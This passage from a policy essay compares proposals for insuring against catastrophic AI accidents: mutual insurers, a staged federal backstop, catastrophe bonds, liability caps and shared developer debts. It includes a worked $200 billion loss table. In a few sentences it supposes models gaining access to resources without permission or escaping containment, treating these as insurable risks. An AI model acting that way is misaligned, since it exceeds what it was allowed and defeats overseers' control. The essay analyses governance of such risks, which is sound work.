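Friedman expects this to make developers monitor one another and share safety tools. A company that finds a way to detect dangerous behaviour in models currently has little reason to share it with a rival, but it would have more reason if it might have to pay for the rival's accident. Congress might need to exempt safety agreements from competition law, because regulators are normally suspicious when an industry's largest companies agree on how to operate.

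AI companies could also set up a mutual insurer. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes that it enforce safety standards, review accidents and pay for research. The nuclear industry has a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes as essential to the industry's self-regulation. But an AI mutual would have far fewer members, and they would have to let direct competitors inspect their most valuable secrets.

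### A federal layer for later

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop now but introduce it in stages. The government would begin by collecting reports of AI incidents and finding out which losses firms cannot insure, so that Congress has this information before it authorizes the backstop. Once the backstop is in place, developers and insurers would pay for losses first, then an industry pool, and the government would pay only for losses beyond what these cover.

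CSIS cites Trout and colleagues for a possible AI scheme with about $500 million of private cover and a pool in the low tens of billions. But Trout and colleagues give $500 million and about $13 billion as the layers of cover for nuclear power, and no equivalent calculation supports the figures for AI.

The staged approach might avoid the rush in which Congress created the terrorism programme. It also deals with a political obstacle. Leung and colleagues write that a federal backstop could absorb the largest losses but has weak support because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act. However, reports of small incidents may reveal little about the chance of a failure that affects everyone. If Congress waits for convincing data on catastrophes, it may not get any until the first one happens.

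CSIS points out that the backstop would cost the government nothing if private insurers managed without it, since it would never pay out. But a guarantee can make developers less careful even before the government pays anything.

### Catastrophe bonds

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes raising money from investors instead of taxpayers. As with Pool Re's bonds, investors could lose their deposits in a disaster. Developers would pay the interest, at a rate that depended on an independent index of their safety practices.

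Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year, and would want an extra return of four to six times that amount for accepting such an uncertain risk. The annual cost would then be 10% to 14% of the money deposited. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which would still cover only a small part of the losses from a major catastrophe.

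Investors would also risk losing money on the bonds just as their technology shares fell. Reti and Weil suggest that some might protect themselves by betting against those shares. If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers had assumed. But investors know much less about the models than the developers do, so they might refuse the bonds even if the risk was low.

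### Who would pay for a $200 billion accident

Suppose a model causes $200 billion of harm and a court holds its developer liable for all of it. The developer has $60 billion that victims can claim and $0.5 billion of insurance. Four other developers have $25 billion each and are equally risky.

The federal backstop below follows the order CSIS recommends. The five developers contribute equally to a $20 billion industry pool, and the government pays the next $100 billion. These amounts are assumptions, since CSIS does not set them. The example shows the backstop with and without a Price-Anderson cap, which would limit the developer's liability to the money in those layers. The catastrophe bonds are worth $5 billion, the highest figure Reti and Weil expect within years.

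| | Insurers and investors | Responsible developer | Other developers | Taxpayers | Left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $0.5bn | $60bn | $0 | $0 | $139.5bn |
| Federal backstop, no liability cap | $0.5bn | $60bn | $16bn | $100bn | $23.5bn |
| Federal backstop with a liability cap | $0.5bn | $4bn | $16bn | $100bn | $79.5bn |
| Shared debts | $0.5bn | $60bn | $100bn | $0 | $39.5bn |
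| Catastrophe bonds | $5.5bn | $60bn | $0 | $0 | $134.5bn |

The liability cap saves the responsible developer $56 billion at the victims' expense. Sharing the debts leaves victims with much less uncompensated loss and costs taxpayers nothing, but each of the other developers would owe about $35 billion and have only $25 billion, so all five would be bankrupt. To prevent this, Friedman's plan would probably need to limit each company's share, which would reduce what victims receive.

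Trout's indemnity could leave taxpayers with the whole $200 billion. If the government collected $200 million a year in fees, it would take 1,000 years to raise that much. The fee is therefore mainly a way to make developers careful.

### Deciding what counts as an AI catastrophe

A radioactive release comes from an identifiable site and can be measured with instruments, whereas an AI catastrophe might have several causes. If terrorists used a model to design a virus, the result could be an AI accident, a terrorist attack and a pandemic, and different schemes and exclusions might apply to each.

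CSIS wants the law to specify in advance what kind of model failure qualifies, how large the losses must be, and who decides. Trout's proposal for exclusive liability would simplify the decision, because a court would not have to divide the blame between a developer and its customers. The court would still have to decide whether the model caused the harm. In the English COVID-19 cases, the Supreme Court treated every infection as an equal cause of the lockdown, but few people would accept the same rule for every program and person involved in a cyberattack.

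Reti and Weil consider three triggers for their bonds. A court judgment would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as a model gaining access to resources without permission, would allow quick payment but might not identify real catastrophes. Using total AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments about which company was responsible, but someone would still have to decide which losses involved AI. They suggest setting money aside as soon as a measurable event occurs, then releasing it when a court confirms liability. This would guarantee the money existed, but victims might wait years for it.

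The choice of definition also affects ordinary insurance. American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents because Price-Anderson covers them. If insurers excluded AI catastrophes in the same way, victims of an event that didn't qualify for the public scheme might have no cover.

### Setting a price without past losses

A fee set to cover the expected loss from a $200 billion disaster would be $20 million a year if the disaster's annual probability were one in 10,000, and $2 billion if it were one in 100. Nobody can say with confidence which probability is closer to the truth. Past losses would soon become less useful for estimating it, because AI models change quickly.

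Weil replies that insurers need only a price at which they are willing to offer cover. They insured satellites before there was any record of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Insurers could base premiums on what they can observe, such as safety tests and how a developer uses its models. Charging more for models that are hard to evaluate would give developers a reason to make them easier to inspect. Premiums could change after a new training run, as workers' compensation premiums do when an employer's payroll turns out larger than expected.

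This reply is persuasive for losses that an insurer might have to pay, but Weil concedes that it fails for the most extreme ones. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe is itself judgment-proof, and competition may push it to ignore the risk. Weil would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of risks that premiums do not reflect.

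Carpenter and colleagues propose an exercise for AI disasters modelled on the US Treasury's yearly terrorism exercise. The terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run, so an AI version would probably be cheap. Insurers would learn where their policies overlapped and how much they might owe. To set a price, they would still need to estimate the probability of a disaster, because the exercise assumes that one has happened.

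### Cover that makes developers less careful

The order in which parties pay can matter as much as the amount. If the accident in the example caused $120 billion of harm instead of $200 billion, the layers of the federal backstop would cover all of it. The responsible developer would lose $4 billion, compared with $60 billion under ordinary liability. The backstop would therefore weaken the developer's incentive to prevent an accident, even without a legal cap on what it owed.

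Friedman avoids this by making the responsible developer pay everything it can before the others owe anything. There might be exceptions, for example if the developer were close to an important safety discovery. Its rivals' payments could then be loans. Friedman also argues that the judgment-proof problem is already a form of moral hazard, in which the public bears the losses a developer can't pay. Making rival developers bear those losses instead would shift them to companies that can help reduce the danger.

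Trout argues that governments will probably help victims anyway, so they could at least charge for it through a compulsory fee. The fee must depend on the risk, however. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the government once set its fee by multiplying a reactor's maximum power by a fixed amount. According to Trout, that cannot have encouraged owners to be more careful once they had chosen a reactor's size. Trout recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, which could have the same weakness unless the fee also varied with each developer's precautions.

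### Losses that cross borders

A model trained in California could cause most of its damage in Europe or India. The terrorism schemes offer little guidance on this because they mainly cover domestic damage. If three-quarters of the $200 billion loss fell abroad and the federal layer covered only domestic losses, taxpayers would provide at most $50 billion. If the layer also covered foreign losses, Congress would have to persuade American voters to compensate people in other countries for a private company's accident.

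Nuclear law has a partial solution. Countries that join the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage must have a national scheme like Price-Anderson, and they contribute to extra compensation after an accident. But the extra money for an American accident is currently only about $57 million, less than 1/3,000 of the loss in the example.

Neither Friedman nor Reti and Weil propose a similar treaty for AI. Bonds could pay victims anywhere, because investors do not need to care where the harm occurs, but the bonds would provide too little money. A developer might avoid Trout's fee by training its models in another country.

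### Harm that money cannot repair

Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than any private fund could pay. In an even worse disaster, there might be no working courts to award damages or, if humanity became extinct, nobody to claim them. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an AI-caused extinction-level event at 5%.

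Nobody could be compensated after extinction, but charging developers beforehand could still discourage them from risking it. Weil wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses. If an escaped model did $10 million of damage, and the same mistake had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, the extra damages would be about $1 billion. Trout objects that such awards might be unconstitutional and that juries would estimate the risk inconsistently. Developers might also choose to spend money on good lawyers rather than on safety.

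Trout's own fee would not depend on a near miss, and it could in principle include the risk of extinction, although neither a government nor a company could pay for one. But the fee would then depend almost entirely on estimates of tiny probabilities. If the agency valued each of 340 million American lives at $10 million, a one in a million chance of losing all of them would add $3.4 billion to the fee, while a one in 100 million chance would add $34 million. Experts have no reliable way to choose between those probabilities, and a developer that believed the lower one would consider the larger fee absurd.

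Weil also argues that many precautions against insurable losses, such as preventing the theft of models and containing them during tests, would reduce the most extreme risks too. The Hugging Face break-in supports this, because it involved containment failures that could also lead to a much worse accident. But the overlap is only partial. An insurer worried about defamation claims will ask for more accurate chatbots, which would do little to stop a model from escaping.

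### Whether insurance makes developers safer

Most of these proposals assume that insurers would make developers more careful. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, treats this as an open question. Insurance creates moral hazard, but insurers can counteract it by inspecting the company, setting conditions and charging less for safer behaviour. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures increase the company's care by more than being insured reduces it.

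The evidence on whether insurers reduce risk is mixed. American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894, and car insurers pay for crash tests that have influenced vehicle design. The Institute for Law & AI explains why an insurer might do more to prevent losses than its customers would. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant gains nothing from the protection this gives the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from every house that does not burn.

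Sceptics, including the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, have documented insurers that did little to prevent losses. Some underpriced their policies to win customers, and others encouraged companies to complete checklists or hide information that might help someone sue them. After studying cyber insurance, the most relevant example, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that regulators should require companies to report AI incidents rather than wait for insurers to collect the data. CSIS says that cyber insurers largely determined companies' security practices but never developed a good way to verify them. Without verification, companies may document the practices insurers require without fully adopting them.

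Trout accepts much of this evidence but thinks insurance could still help with catastrophic AI risks, because developers' existing incentives to prevent them are so weak. In Trout's view, this would require a narrow legal mandate that covers only catastrophes, encourages a specialist insurer or mutual, and bars developers from relying on wholly owned captive insurers. A broad requirement to buy ordinary insurance would be worse. Trout's employer could profit from compulsory AI insurance, but other organisations funded this research, and the narrow mandate would benefit existing insurers less than a broad one.

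The evidence does not settle the question, because insurers have never supervised a technology that changes this quickly and could cause losses this large. It does suggest that compulsory insurance would achieve little unless the insurer had enough money at stake and enough access to inspect the models.

Others doubt that developers should get any protection in return. Weil would make them carry insurance but leave their liability uncapped. A company with legal immunity has little reason to do more than the immunity requires. Trout answers that a limit makes liability easier to insure, and that insurers cannot promise unlimited sums. But most insurance policies have a limit, and a developer's policy could have one even if its liability were uncapped.

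Weil's position is stronger on this point, at least for losses that a developer could pay. Beyond that level, uncapped liability adds no further deterrence and no money for victims, so it cannot replace a backstop. A government could combine the two by paying victims first and then claiming everything the responsible developer had left, which would protect the public but not the company's owners.

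### What carries over from terrorism and pandemics

The terrorism schemes suggest that insurers may withdraw quickly after the first AI catastrophe, and that governments should define qualifying events and set deadlines for decisions before one happens. The pandemic plans suggest that public money may be hard to recover afterwards, because an AI disaster could reduce the value of every developer at once, just as a pandemic closes the businesses that would have to pay a surcharge. CSIS lists pandemics among the risks that insurers agreed to cover once a government took the largest losses, but Congress never created such a scheme for pandemics.

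Governments might also order a developer to switch off a dangerous model. Thousands of firms that depended on it could then lose income without suffering direct damage, as restaurants did in 2020. An AI scheme would have to specify whether the developer owed them anything.

Low take-up is less of a problem for AI liability than for terrorism. Terrorism cover helps only the firms that buy it, but liability insurance pays people who have bought no cover themselves, as it did for the families near Three Mile Island. The cost of AI cover would be harder to spread, however. The American terrorism programme can collect surcharges from policyholders across the country, and Price-Anderson can charge the operators of 95 reactors, whereas five AI developers would have to pay $3 billion each to match the nuclear pool's $15 billion.

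The biggest difference between AI and terrorism risk is that AI developers create the hazard. An office tower owner with cheap terrorism cover may spend too little on protection, but does not create the terrorist threat. A developer with cheap AI cover can release a dangerous model sooner or train a more powerful one. Free reinsurance, which the United States provides for terrorism, would therefore be a worse bargain for AI. A charge that varied with risk could do more good for AI than for terrorism, because the developer paying it could make the model safer.
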